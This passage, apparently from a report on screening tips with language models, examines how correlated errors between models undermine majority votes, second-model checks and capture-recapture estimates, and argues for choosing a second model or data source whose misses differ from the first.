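The last row uses the average correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports between the errors of three forecasting models across 568 questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the correlation in both cases arises because the same unexpected events cause errors in all the forecasts. Forecasting errors also differ from missed threats, so 0.77 is an illustration, not a measurement of the correlation at a tip center.

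*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, from a comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even from different companies, so replacing both models with better ones may make their remaining misses more alike.

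Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to judging a tip. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This may overstate how similar the models' errors are, because an eccentric human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. The 20% is not an error rate, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but it shows how much less additional opinions add when the models have similar preferences.

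More recent models show similar agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

For rare threats, a majority vote could therefore discard the one correct warning. Having people read every report that any model flags would avoid this, but they would have to read many false alarms. If 15 models each wrongly flagged an independent, random 1% of harmless reports, together they would flag 14% of the pile, or about 208,000 reports. The total would be lower if the models tended to flag the same harmless reports, but then they would probably also miss more of the same threats.

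Checks can also miss errors that models share. Two models with 95% sensitivity whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 would both miss about two of the 50 threats each year. Capture-recapture would put that number close to zero, because the two lists of caught threats would be almost identical. A similar error arises if a model grades an elusion sample instead of a person. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marked another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

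A center should therefore choose a second model by how many of the first one's misses it catches, which may mean choosing a less accurate model. A model with a sensitivity of only 60%, but whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, would recover 1.5 of the 2.5 misses. The model with 95% sensitivity and a correlation of 0.77 would recover about 0.5. Staff can compare candidates using inserted test reports. If the first model misses 15 of 300 tests, they can run those 15 through each candidate. Because 15 is a small sample, a candidate that caught three of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

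Using different information may help more than using a different model, as it does with human reviewers. A second model could work from the call recording, the tipster's original message, or earlier reports about the same person instead of the synopsis. The center would then have to keep the original material after closing a report, under the same limits on access and storage time as the rest of the file.
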